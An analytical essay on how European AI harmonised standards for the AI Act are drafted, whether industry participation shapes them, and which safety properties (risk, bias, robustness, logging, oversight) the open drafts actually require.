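A working group often begins with no draft and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and shape the draft from the start. The closer the standard stays to the policy, the less the company has to change. Whoever supplies the text also has an advantage under the consensus rule, because the text stays in unless somebody objects and persuades the others.

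Small companies do this as well. An expert who runs one told Gornet that getting a machine-learning concept defined to match the company's product was indirect business development. A campaigner summed up the same approach as "contribute, contribute, contribute". At this stage, influence depends on having usable text ready. Large companies can do this more often, but others can do it too.

In an example from outside AI, Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute about a European lift standard whose drafters came mainly from Europe's five dominant manufacturers. They chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for people with poor eyesight, and the European Commission declined to cite the standard because it failed accessibility requirements. Unlike most stories in these interviews, this one includes an official decision that supports the complaint. It also shows that the Commission's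 final check can work.

Once a group has a draft, the editor compiles the comments and directs the rewriting. The convenor judges whether there is consensus, which Gornet's interviewees defined in different ways. Some said it means the absence of sustained opposition. Others mentioned support from about two thirds of the countries, or said that an objection counts only if good reasons support it. A convenor who decides whether someone's reasons are good enough has power over the text. Neither Gornet nor Corporate Europe Observatory reports a case in which a convenor used that power to favour an employer, so the evidence shows only that convenors have the opportunity to do so.

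JTC 21 is so short of active members that people with no experience of standards, or no technical knowledge of AI, sometimes become editors or convenors soon after showing an interest. One of Gornet's interviewees had led work on a standard and thought in hindsight that someone more competent should have done it. A campaign group could also take such a post if it had someone with the time.

### Moving a dispute to the international level

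Gornet heard one estimate that about 80% of JTC 21's experts also take part in SC 42. These experts can propose to settle a question in SC 42 instead. People told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 experts would announce that SC 42 was about to discuss a file, which left out anyone who couldn't attend that discussion.

This is possible because the Vienna and Frankfurt agreements give priority to international standards. If SC 42 is already working on a subject, its supporters can argue that Europe should wait for the result. The move particularly affects ANEC and ETUC, which have a guaranteed place in European standards work but no automatic right to join ISO and IEC committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that even with such a right they would need to double their resources.

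Some interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying European work to keep it at the international level. Supporters of ISO told Gornet that otherwise the same experts would have to write two standards on one subject and companies would have to comply with both. They also said the Commission's deadlines left little time to start again. Either motive could lead to the same vote. Delaying tactics do not always succeed, since the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 ended with JTC 21 writing its own standard.

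### The case for industry, and complaints from smaller firms

People who have never built an AI system may well write a test that nobody can run. Industry experts told Gornet that they bring knowledge no one else has and the staff to finish the work. Some interviewees outside the large companies agreed. The small-company expert who wanted to remove multinationals from the national delegations and treat each as a separate country conceded that the delegations would then lose experience and knowledge of the process.

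The critics of large companies include other companies. Kilian and colleagues list unequal participation and influence among the main problems they found. Another is the time available to implement the standards, which they put at about six months when companies need at least twelve. They also say that large American technology and consulting companies often make up the majority of participants. They give no count, and the claim doesn't fit Corporate Europe Observatory's list, on which fewer than a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies. The complaint about influence may still be right, since a minority can dominate a committee.

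An expert for small firms told Gornet that they generally prefer standards with specific instructions, whereas large companies often want to keep requirements general. If a standard is vague, a large company can afford to prove compliance in another way, but a small one may have nothing else to rely on.

However, some experts in both industry and civil society had preferences that lead to fairly general standards. The industry experts wanted companies to set their own thresholds, while the civil society experts wanted standards to demand transparency and leave decisions about rights to others. The strongest calls for technical detail came from computer scientists, mostly academics. Adding more campaigners to a committee therefore wouldn't necessarily produce stricter tests, and the kind of non-industry expert who joined might matter a good deal.

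Some civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that their active participation in the working groups was improving the protection of fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute heard more discouraging accounts. After ETUC commented on a 60-page standard, Saint-Aubin found its suggestions in a single footnote. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line.

David Filip, a standards expert who takes part in JTC 21's work, told the institute that even industry experts are "lucky" if one to three lines of their contributions survive the editing, which makes these results look less damning. The number of lines is also a poor measure of influence, because a single word can turn a recommendation into a requirement.

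One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had seen, but some said that efforts at inclusion had slowed the work. They said new members reopened questions the group had nearly settled, or misunderstood the procedure. Gornet heard the same complaint. Roberts and Ziosi trace much of the problem to people who can't attend consistently, in large part because they lack time and money. So the delay comes at least partly from irregular attendance rather than diversity itself, and a committee with the same mix of people might work faster if they all attended every week.

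### The frontier developers that stayed away

Accounts of domination by "Big Tech" mostly concern established companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. Roberts and Ziosi heard that several developers of the most advanced AI, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. But Google and Meta, which also develop frontier AI, were on the British mirror committee's list when Corporate Europe Observatory examined it for a January 2025 report.

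The interviewees said the younger companies have no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. Telephone companies need common standards so that their customers can call people on other networks, whereas a chatbot works without any agreement between its developer and a competitor. AI standards mostly aim to limit harm to other people, so a developer benefits less from helping to write them unless regulators or customers demand compliance. The EU's presumption of conformity might increase that benefit, but mainly for companies that sell high-risk systems.

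Roberts and Ziosi's finding describes the situation in 2025. Without public membership lists, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI or similar companies have since become active, so the finding is weak evidence about the committees at the end of 2026.

Developers that stay away from the committees can still influence standards. According to Roberts and Ziosi, these developers put their effort into faster-moving organisations that publish similar documents. One of these, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry association that OpenAI co-founded, and it issues technical reports on safety. Another, the engineering consortium MLCommons, develops safety benchmarks and has a formal liaison with ISO and IEC's AI committees. A test devised at MLCommons could end up in an international standard even if the people who devised it never joined a national delegation, and a count of committee members would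 not include them.

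## Statistical studies of influence in other standards bodies

Measuring how often companies succeed in influencing a standard requires records of many decisions and who took part in each, which AI committees don't publish. Roberts and Ziosi relied on interviews partly because many standards bodies don't disclose who proposed a standard. Records for internet and mobile phone standards are much more open, and economists have used them to test whether participation affects the outcome.

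The main difficulty is that companies tend to attend meetings on standards in which they already have a stake. A company with excellent radio technology will probably send people to meetings on radio standards, and the committee may well adopt its technology. But the committee might have done so even if the company hadn't attended. Simply comparing companies that attend with companies that don't will therefore tend to overstate the effect of attending.

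### Delay in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that run the internet. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers, but the share of participants from companies grew from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, a manuscript of a paper published in 2012) tested whether this shift slowed the IETF's work.

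The study covers 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured commercial participation as the share of .com and .net addresses among the email domains on a group's mailing list, and called this the "suit-to-beard ratio". The outcome was the number of days between a draft's first submission and its final revision.

Commercially important subjects may also be technically harder, which would slow the work regardless of who attended. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with a second kind of IETF document, which describes an idea without endorsing it as a standard. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them. They took 595 days on average, compared with 774 for standards. The gap grew by 7.8 days for each percentage-point increase in commercial participation.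 Since the commercial share rose by about 30 points, that comes to roughly eight extra months for a typical standard.

| Method | Extra days per percentage point of commercial participation |
|---|---|
| Standards compared with the other documents | 7.8 |
| Same comparison, using only closely matched documents | 6.8 |
| Same comparison, within each working group | 5.4 |
| Same comparison, allowing for drafts that switched from one kind to the other | 12.3 |
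| Standards alone | 4.2 |

The estimates vary by a factor of three, but all have the same sign. The effect was also largest for standards close to the applications people use, where a new standard was most likely to threaten a company's existing product. This fits Simcoe's explanation that companies were holding out for their own technology.

The study measures delay, though, which doesn't necessarily make a standard worse. In Simcoe's model, members who hold out longer can end up with better technology, unless their compromises reduce its quality.

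Another of Simcoe's results may matter more for AI committees. The extra delay for standards was three to six months longer when an author came from a university or non-profit. Simcoe suggests that these authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they can't give way on one in return for a favour on another. A campaign group with a single expert in JTC 21 has the same problem. The evidence for this result is weaker, however, because the effect fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant when Simcoe compared drafts within the same working group.

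### Patents in mobile phone standards

Mobile phone standards let researchers measure influence over content more directly. Many of these standards include patented technology that manufacturers can't avoid using, and the owners of these "essential" patents can charge for licences. If companies that take part in developing a standard get more of their patents into it than the quality of the technology explains, they are probably changing its content.

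*An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims in compatibility standards* (Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari, 2011) compared 752 US patents that their owners had declared essential to W-CDMA, a third-generation mobile standard, with about 10,000 randomly chosen patents from the same technical fields and years. The study measured each patent's technical value by how often later patents cited it, and participation by the number of projects the owner had supported in 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that developed W-CDMA.

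Participation predicted whether a patent was on the essential list more strongly than citations did. Support for about eleven more projects (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds by between 1.8 and 2.5, depending on what else the model included. An increase of one standard deviation in citations multiplied the odds by 1.3 or 1.4.

Some of the models control for a company's size, research spending and patent portfolio. But Bekkers and colleagues acknowledge that a company may support many projects because it is good at the technology, so they repeated the analysis using each company's voting weight in the European telecommunications standards body, which depends on its revenue. The results were similar. This only partly solves the problem, because companies with large telecoms revenues also have large stakes in telecoms standards.

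The list is a further weakness because owners decide which patents to declare and the standards body doesn't check them. The body requires its members to declare relevant patents but can't require outsiders to do so. A company that takes part could therefore have more patents on the list even if it didn't change the standard.

Kang's thesis *Patents in Standards and Innovation* (2014), which has a chapter co-written with Bekkers, deals better with the problem of existing stakes by looking at the timing of patent applications around 77 meetings of a 3GPP radio group between 1999 and 2010. The table gives the average number of applications per week for patents that their owners later declared essential.

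| Period | Inventors who attended meetings | Other inventors at the same companies | Companies that didn't take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days before a meeting | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| During a meeting | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| All other weeks | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A company's general stake in mobile phones hardly changes from one week to the next, so it can't explain why people who attended filed three times as many of these patents just before a meeting. The timing could be innocent, because in many countries an inventor who presents an idea before filing can lose the right to patent it, so any careful company would file first. But later patents cited these last-minute ones less often than other essential patents by the same group of inventors, which suggests they were less important technically. Kang also found that, among 14,524 patents by people who had attended, those filed in the week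 before a meeting had about 1.7 times the odds of being listed as essential.

The two explanations are compatible. Some of the patents probably covered small but useful solutions to problems the group was working on, while others were attempts to get patented technology into the standard. Kang reports that a former research director at a multinational described sending staff to meetings and having them draft patent applications in the hotel afterwards, based on ideas they had just heard from other participants.

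Some influence comes from outside the committee. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed companies in 3GPP over time and found that those active in outside technical consortia contributed more to new specifications. Companies that had become central in the committees could then shape the text further by requesting changes. Following companies over time helps separate the effect of joining a consortium from lasting differences between companies, but a company may still join because it has just developed something it wants in the standard.

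Companies may also attend standards meetings for reasons other than shaping the text. Bar and Leiponen (2014) found that companies contribute to standards partly to improve their position in a network of cooperating firms. Bekkers and colleagues suggest that such relationships make participants more willing to accept each other's patents, as long as they can add their own.

### National positions in ISO and IEC

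Büthe and Mattli studied ISO and IEC, the parent organisations of SC 42, and the board that sets international accounting rules. They surveyed more than 2,000 companies and held over 200 interviews, and they summarise the results in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011). The part on product standards covered managers in five countries, according to *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies* (University of Oxford).

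In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that a country's companies had more influence over international standards if they heard about new work early and could agree on a single position. National and regional standards bodies helped European companies do both for product standards, and European interests tended to prevail in ISO and IEC. American companies were better organised in finance, and American interests tended to prevail in accounting rules.

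This reversal is the strongest part of the evidence, because the United States had a large economic stake in both fields, so its size alone can't explain why it won in one and lost in the other. However, accounting and product standards differ in many other ways, and the surveys rely on companies' accounts of their own experience. The study is also better evidence of which country's companies win than of whether companies win against everyone else. For SC 42, it suggests that early information and an agreed national position may matter more than the number of people a country sends.

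### When the standard protects somebody else

The figures from these studies don't apply to AI. Nobody can use Simcoe's 7.8 days to estimate how much faster JTC 21 would finish with fewer company employees. The broader finding, that active participants get more than they would on technical merit alone, is more likely to apply, because AI committees also rely on members to supply text and reach consensus. But most of the evidence concerns standards that make products work together, whereas AI safety standards mostly aim to limit harm to other people.

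Companies may disagree about the details of a compatibility standard, but they all lose if it works badly. A weak AI safety standard saves developers the cost of meeting strict requirements, but it harms people such as job applicants rejected by a biased system, who are very unlikely to be on the committee.

This could strengthen companies' influence. When Qualcomm gets a patent into a mobile standard, its competitors may have to pay for it, so they have good reason to object. If a committee removes an expensive safety test from an AI standard, every developer saves money and none has much reason to object. Delay can also help AI developers, while a phone company can't sell compatible products until there is a standard. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because the standards were late, which gave developers who wanted more time what they wanted, whether or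 not any of them had caused the delay.

The closest statistical evidence on this point comes from ecolabels, the seals that mark products as better for the environment. In *The institutional design of ecolabels*, Darnall, Ji and Potoski (2020) compared the rules of 189 labels on whether they set environmental targets, required outside audits and made companies correct failures. Labels run by independent organisations had the strongest rules, and those run by industry associations had the weakest. Government labels were in between, but closer to industry's.

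This result is what one would expect if people who must pay to comply with strict rules write weaker ones. But it doesn't isolate the effect of participation, because an environmental group that starts a label wants it to be strict from the beginning. An industry association has more control over its own label than any company has over JTC 21. The data are also self-reported, from a survey of the labels' managers.

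Companies that dislike a strict ecolabel can promote a weaker one. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) describes a coalition of industry groups that attacked LEED, a non-profit organisation's green building standard, because it restricted certain plastics and forest products. The coalition promoted a weaker alternative called Green Globes. An AI developer can't get a presumption of conformity from a rival standard that the Commission hasn't cited, so it has more reason to fight a strict standard inside the official committee.

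There are also reasons to expect companies to have less influence on AI standards. A patent that a standard requires earns money for its owner, while a vague safety clause helps all developers, including those that sent nobody to help write it, so each may prefer to let another company do the work. A developer that can afford to prove compliance without the standards may also care little about their content.

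Commercial influence on AI standards would be harder to detect, whatever its strength. Simcoe could detect commercial interests because disagreements between companies took time. If the companies on an AI committee all wanted a weak text, they might finish early, and by the same measure the committee would appear to be working well. A missing robustness test has no named owner, as a patent does, and there is no obvious equivalent of patent citations for the quality of a safety requirement. A study that copied these methods and found no effect in AI would therefore be poor evidence that there was none.

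### A possible test for AI standards

JTC 21 could give researchers its successive drafts, the comments on them and the commenters' employers without publishing anyone's name. Codes for individuals and labels such as "developer", "testing company" or "trade union" would be enough, as long as consultants also disclosed their clients.

The researchers could then build a table with one row for each proposed change. People who didn't know who had proposed the change would judge whether it strengthened a requirement or weakened it, for example by turning "shall" into "should", dropping a numerical limit or removing an outside test. The next draft would show whether the committee had accepted the change. Part of this could be automatic. Simcoe counted words such as "must" and "should" in the first version of each IETF draft, as a sign of whether its authors meant it to become a standard.

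A higher acceptance rate for companies wouldn't prove influence, because their comments might simply be better. Researchers would need something that changes who attends a meeting without changing its subject, and timetable clashes might do this. Gornet's interviewees described sitting in two online meetings at once, and an organisation with only one expert has to neglect one of them. If stricter wording fared worse when meetings clashed than when they didn't, the expert's presence was probably making a difference. The comparison would need to include every clashing meeting, whether or not the expert chose it, because experts will usually choose the meeting they think matters more. The researchers would also have to check that nobody had arranged the clashes on purpose.

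Researchers studying AI standards could also use comparison documents, as Simcoe did. Standards bodies publish technical reports as well as standards, and companies have less reason to weaken the reports because they contain no requirements. If higher company attendance predicted the removal of risks named in early drafts of standards, but not of reports, differences in technical difficulty would be a less likely explanation for the removals.

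JTC 21 has too few standards for a study that treats each standard as one case, but it may have enough comments. To detect a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 40% with the usual 80% probability, researchers would need nearly 400 comments from each side. They would need more if comments settled at the same meeting tend to have similar outcomes, as they usually do. With 20 comments per meeting and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the number would rise to about 1,100 from each side. Companies and consultancies could probably supply that many. Civil society groups might not, in which case researchers would have to pool several standards or add SC 42's records.

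Even complete records of comments would omit a test that nobody proposed, perhaps because everyone expected the proposal to fail. The researchers could catch some of these omissions by listing suitable tests from the technical literature before reading the drafts, then checking whether each test ever appeared in a draft.

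## Which safety properties the standards include, and which they leave out

JTC 21 keeps its working drafts private, but outsiders can read at least part of three texts that have reached public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October draft on quality management, is free on the Greek standards body's website. Two CEN drafts from May 2026 have free samples. The sample of *AI Risk Management* ends in the definitions, and the sample of *prEN 18229-1*, which covers logging, ends partway through the main requirements. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the complete risk draft from €173.40. The catalogue entries for the risk and logging drafts list publication dates in March and May 2027, after the Commission's request expires, so the wording may still change.

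Comparing these texts with the AI Act shows which of the law's goals have become requirements. If a goal is missing, the committee's members might be responsible, but the gap could also result from the law, the state of research or the consensus rule.

### Thresholds, tests, processes and advice

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter checks the rankings. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A standard could turn this requirement into any of four kinds of clause. The examples are invented.

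| Kind of clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold | In a trial, recruiters shall catch at least 80% of the errors that the provider has planted |
| Test | The provider shall plant errors in a trial and report how many the recruiters catch |
| Process | The provider shall decide how to check that recruiters catch errors, and record its reasons |
| Advice | The provider should train recruiters to look for errors |

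If recruiters catch only 30% of the planted errors, the software fails the threshold. It still meets the requirement to test, but customers can at least see the result. Under the process clause, the provider might never plant any errors. It could instead ask recruiters whether they feel confident and write down why it thinks that is enough. A provider can ignore the advice and still conform.

The choice between "shall" and "should" matters legally because a document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The draft on quality management uses both words. Providers "shall" make a specific role responsible for approving the measures that control risk, but they "should" encourage different parts of the company to work in a consistent way. An auditor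 can therefore refuse to confirm conformity if nobody approves the measures, but can only recommend changes if departments work inconsistently.

An anonymous expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that requirements cost industry a lot of money and that lobbying had often limited ISO/IEC standards to recommendations. The group gives no example of a clause that changed from a requirement to a recommendation.

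"Shall" doesn't guarantee much by itself, though. Many requirements in the quality management draft begin "the provider shall determine" or "the provider shall establish", and a provider can meet some of them by making a decision and recording it. The JRC warned that a large number of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

### Two definitions of risk

ISO's management standards mostly address risks to an organisation's objectives, which can be very different from the harm to people that the AI Act mostly addresses.

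A company might build hiring software for its own use and have 50 jobs to fill from 5,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are well qualified. If the software wrongly rejects 300 of the 1,000, the company can still choose from 700 good applicants, so the errors barely affect it, but 300 people lose a fair chance of a job. If 200 of the qualified applicants are over 50, and 150 of the 300 wrongly rejected come from that group, the software has rejected 75% of the qualified older applicants and about 19% of the qualified younger ones. This age gap leaves the company no worse off.

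If the company puts its chance of losing a discrimination case at 2% and the cost at €500,000, its expected loss is €10,000, so repairing the software for €60,000 looks like a poor investment. Under the Act's definition, however, it has to count the harm to applicants whether or not any of them sues. The expert who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

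ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the Commission rejected, does require companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, so a company that followed it couldn't simply overlook the 300 applicants. But the standard lets the company decide how to weigh those effects against its other objectives.

The European draft on risk management takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and IEC wrote for product safety standards. SC 42 could have used that definition too, but it used the one for managing organisations. According to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged this until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. A more mixed committee might have noticed the problem sooner.

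JTC 21 had to change Guide 51's definition of harm because it didn't cover fundamental rights. The draft adds "interference" with those rights, and defines interference broadly enough to include cases where nobody suffers any damage. A note gives the example of a person who "accesses my personal information without my consent". Standards rarely use the first person, so whoever wrote the note probably had little experience writing them.

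The draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't set an acceptable level. It defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society" and leaves the provider to work out what those values allow. The company with the hiring software would have to decide how many qualified people it may wrongly reject. An annex covers how to set such criteria for fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning its content is advice.

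The draft's scope has also narrowed. Its catalogue entry still carries a Slovenian summary, apparently of an earlier version, which covers effects on individuals, organisations, the market and society. The 2026 scope covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope before the enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The October 2025 draft on quality management counted damage to property or the environment as harm in itself, but the May 2026 draft on risk counts such damage only if it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

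### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, seven months after the Commission's first request for European standards. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited it in SC 42 and was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21. The anonymous expert quoted by the group described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for Article 17, the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The push was understandable, because such companies could then run one system in every market.

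Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act concerns products. His objection is only partly convincing, because Article 17 of the Act is largely about how the provider organises its work. The definition of risk was a more serious problem.

According to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fully match the Act. By September, JTC 21 had adopted a separate European project on quality management. It had also declined to develop its standards on risk and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context", as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported. The Commission later formally rejected ISO/IEC 42001.

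Corporate Europe Observatory says the work on quality management was delayed by more than a year. The dates are consistent with that, as sixteen months passed between the first request and the September newsletter. But the committee would have needed some of this time anyway to agree on the project's scope and find people to do the work.

The two sides agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and depart from it where the Act required. According to the notes in the October 2025 draft, its clauses on management's duties, quality policy and quality objectives are modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001, and an annex maps the draft onto that standard. In the draft, however, risk means harm to people, and quality means compliance with the Act, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also counts customers' expectations. Another note is a warning to providers not to confuse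 risks to the management system with risks from the AI system.

The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 lost the main argument, even though a Microsoft employee did the drafting. The replacement still reused some of ISO/IEC 42001's text, but this isn't good evidence of improper influence, because the JRC had itself recommended borrowing suitable clauses.

The formal vote on the European standard closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026). The scope of the published version, which standards bodies sell, now singles out providers of high-risk systems and no longer mentions "improvement" of the management system, so the text may differ from the free draft in other ways too. CEN has separately put forward ISO/IEC 42001 as *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, so it may still become a European standard, available to companies that want it for other reasons.

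### The Commission's own comparisons

Before the dispute ended, the Joint Research Centre had compared the international standards under consideration with the Act. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that these standards partly covered the Act's requirements. JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps.

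The centre's 2024 brief examined each of the Act's requirements and found that international work often focused on the organisation using AI. It also found that existing international standards didn't address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The Commission's request excludes general-purpose models themselves, but the standards it calls for must still work for high-risk systems built on them.

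The European Commission's February 2025 review of JTC 21's own drafts criticised their level of detail and structure, among other things. The Commission hasn't disclosed whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed, or which drafts were worst. Vagueness seems more likely, because the review's checklist included clear wording and reproducible tests.

JTC 21 has since split its combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still one document in January 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, now lists a separate draft for each topic. The change must be recent, since the May 2026 draft on risk still refers to the combined version. The split is consistent with the Commission's criticism of the structure, but the committee may simply have wanted to send the logging draft to enquiry without waiting for the other two.

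### Bias

Europe has adopted two ISO/IEC documents on bias, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025). TR 24027 is a technical report, so a company can't pass or fail it. TS 12791 is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but can't be a harmonised standard.

How a standard measures bias matters a great deal. Treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy is tempting because developers already measure accuracy, and they could check whether the software is less accurate for one group of applicants than for another.

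| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Unqualified applicants wrongly accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of qualified applicants rejected | 10% | 40% |

In this invented example, accuracy is identical, yet a qualified person in group B is four times as likely to be rejected. If a standard required providers to compare only accuracy, they would find no bias. It could require them to compare wrongful rejections instead, but that measure won't suit every system, and choosing a measure is partly a decision about what counts as discrimination.

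Article 10 of the Act deals with bias mainly through the data used to build a system. The JRC wanted European standards to specify how to measure whether data are representative, correct and complete. It also wanted measures aimed at the risks to people, which it found missing from international work.

According to its title, the European draft, prEN 18283, covers "concepts, measures and requirements" for managing bias. The text doesn't appear to be openly available, so outsiders can't tell whether it would set any limit on the gap between 10% and 40%. Hallensleben told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. For example, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the group that a standard might require a company to take a certain number of steps to find and reduce bias in its data, and the company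 could take them all and still sell a system that discriminates.

### Robustness and cybersecurity

Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 15 requires robustness but sets no measure or limit for it, and acknowledges that good benchmarks are still missing. When the paper was written, the only international document on robustness that Europe had adopted was a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which surveys ways of assessing neural networks and doesn't cover other kinds of AI.

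Tamponi and colleagues argue that nobody can test robustness until they have settled what should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand. A system that reads medical scans has to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, and hiring software with unusual CV layouts. Which errors matter also depends on the use. A video filter for children should block anything doubtful, even if it blocks harmless videos, and a shop may accept some false alarms to catch more shoplifters.

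One proposal combines general standards for shared principles and terms, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests that providers can add to. The argument for it works well against a universal test, but it doesn't rule out tests for common uses. For example, a standard for hiring software could require the provider to submit the same CV in ten layouts and report how often the ranking changes.

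The JRC similarly expected standards to define how providers choose robustness measures and the conditions under which they test them, but not to list every technique or prescribe one way of measuring robustness for every system.

The centre found that existing information security standards would partly cover AI cybersecurity, but not attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Work on those attacks had mostly produced guidance. The centre wanted standards to set security objectives and require tests of whether a system meets them, because a fixed list of protections would soon be out of date.

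### Logging and transparency

Logging has some of the firmest requirements in the open drafts. Under CEN's draft, an AI system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider then answers questions about possible harms, and the answers determine which further requirements apply. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause.

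This rule could be stricter than the Act, which requires providers to keep logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Rejected applicants might need years to discover a pattern of discrimination. But providers answer the questions themselves, and a provider that regards a lost job opportunity as reversible would avoid the stricter rule.

The draft is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise people in a crowd. It has separate clauses on recording the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the result. Article 12 of the Act lists the same four items.

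For transparency, the JRC thought an international taxonomy then in preparation could be a solid foundation, provided it covered risks to individuals and society. Such a taxonomy sorts the information people might disclose about an AI system but doesn't require them to disclose it, so a European standard has to add the requirements. The JRC wanted these to make the information complete, accessible and understandable to its intended audience.

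Article 13 requires information for the organisations using the system, so a standard could meet it in full without giving a rejected job applicant any information. Another article of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision, but the Commission's request doesn't cover that article. Campaigners on the committee could push for clearer instructions to employers, but they would struggle to justify a duty to inform applicants.

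### Human oversight

The JRC considered it impossible to prescribe oversight measures for every AI system, since such measures range from better explanations of decisions to staff training. It still expected standards to produce "verifiable outcomes". In particular, it wanted them to define what a provider must consider when testing whether oversight prevents harm, with real people taking part where necessary.

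The Act's only numerical requirement for human oversight is that at least two people confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It sets no equivalent requirement for hiring, credit or education.

The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, doesn't appear to be publicly available either. Once it is, it will be important to check whether it requires a trial with planted errors or something similar. An "override" button would look like oversight to an inspector, but it does little good if recruiters hardly ever press it.

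| Property | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | prEN 18228 (enquiry draft) | A process, with an acceptable level that the provider sets |
| Quality management | EN 18286 (published) | Mostly processes, judging by the enquiry draft |
| Bias | ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Advice |
| Bias | prEN 18283 (draft) | Requirements, but the text is closed |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Advice on assessing neural networks |
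| Logging | prEN 18229-1 (enquiry draft) | A required capability, then a process for deciding what to log |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 (draft) | Closed |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Closed |

None of the open texts appears to set a numerical threshold for how well an AI system has to perform.

### Whether participation explains the gaps

Companies have good reason to like standards that let them set their own limits. But the missing thresholds are weak evidence of corporate influence, because the JRC, which sells no AI products, didn't expect universal thresholds either. It wanted standards that require providers to choose thresholds and prove they are suitable. If the final standards don't require that proof either, the case for corporate influence will be stronger.

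The logging draft is the best evidence that a vague law leads to a vague standard. The draft has a clause for each item that Article 12 lists for recording, but it leaves much more to the provider where the Act is general. The same committee wrote both parts of the draft, so a difference in membership can't explain the contrast. But companies lobbied over the Act, and they may have caused some of its vagueness.

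The change in the definition of risk also seems to come more from the law than from the committee's membership. Gornet's interviewee said that 80% of JTC 21's experts also take part in SC 42. If that is roughly right, many of the same people accepted one definition in SC 42 and the other in JTC 21, where they were writing for the Act and the Commission would check the result. The remaining experts may still have made a difference, since JTC 21 is probably the more mixed committee. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the 2025 questionnaire that showed a non-industry majority there.

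Immature methods are a good explanation for how the standards treat robustness, since researchers outside the committee also find that the right test depends on the use. They don't explain why the draft standard on risk sets no acceptable level of risk. Its sentence on acceptable risk closely follows one in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Medical device makers have managed risk this way for years, so neither the novelty of AI nor the influence of the largest technology companies can be the original reason. Industry influence in general could still be, since device makers presumably also preferred to set their own limits.

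Energy use has fared poorly in the standards even though an electricity meter can measure it, so committees don't simply prefer properties that are easy to measure. Portail Qualité lists a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI, but the report contains no requirements, and the risk draft has narrowed its definition of harm. Participation could explain this, since the environmental organisation ECOS mostly watches JTC 21's work. But the Act's rules for high-risk systems concern people's health, safety and rights. The Act also tells the Commission to request standardisation work on energy use, yet none of the ten items in the Commission's request covers it. ECOS would have had trouble fixing that omission inside the committee.

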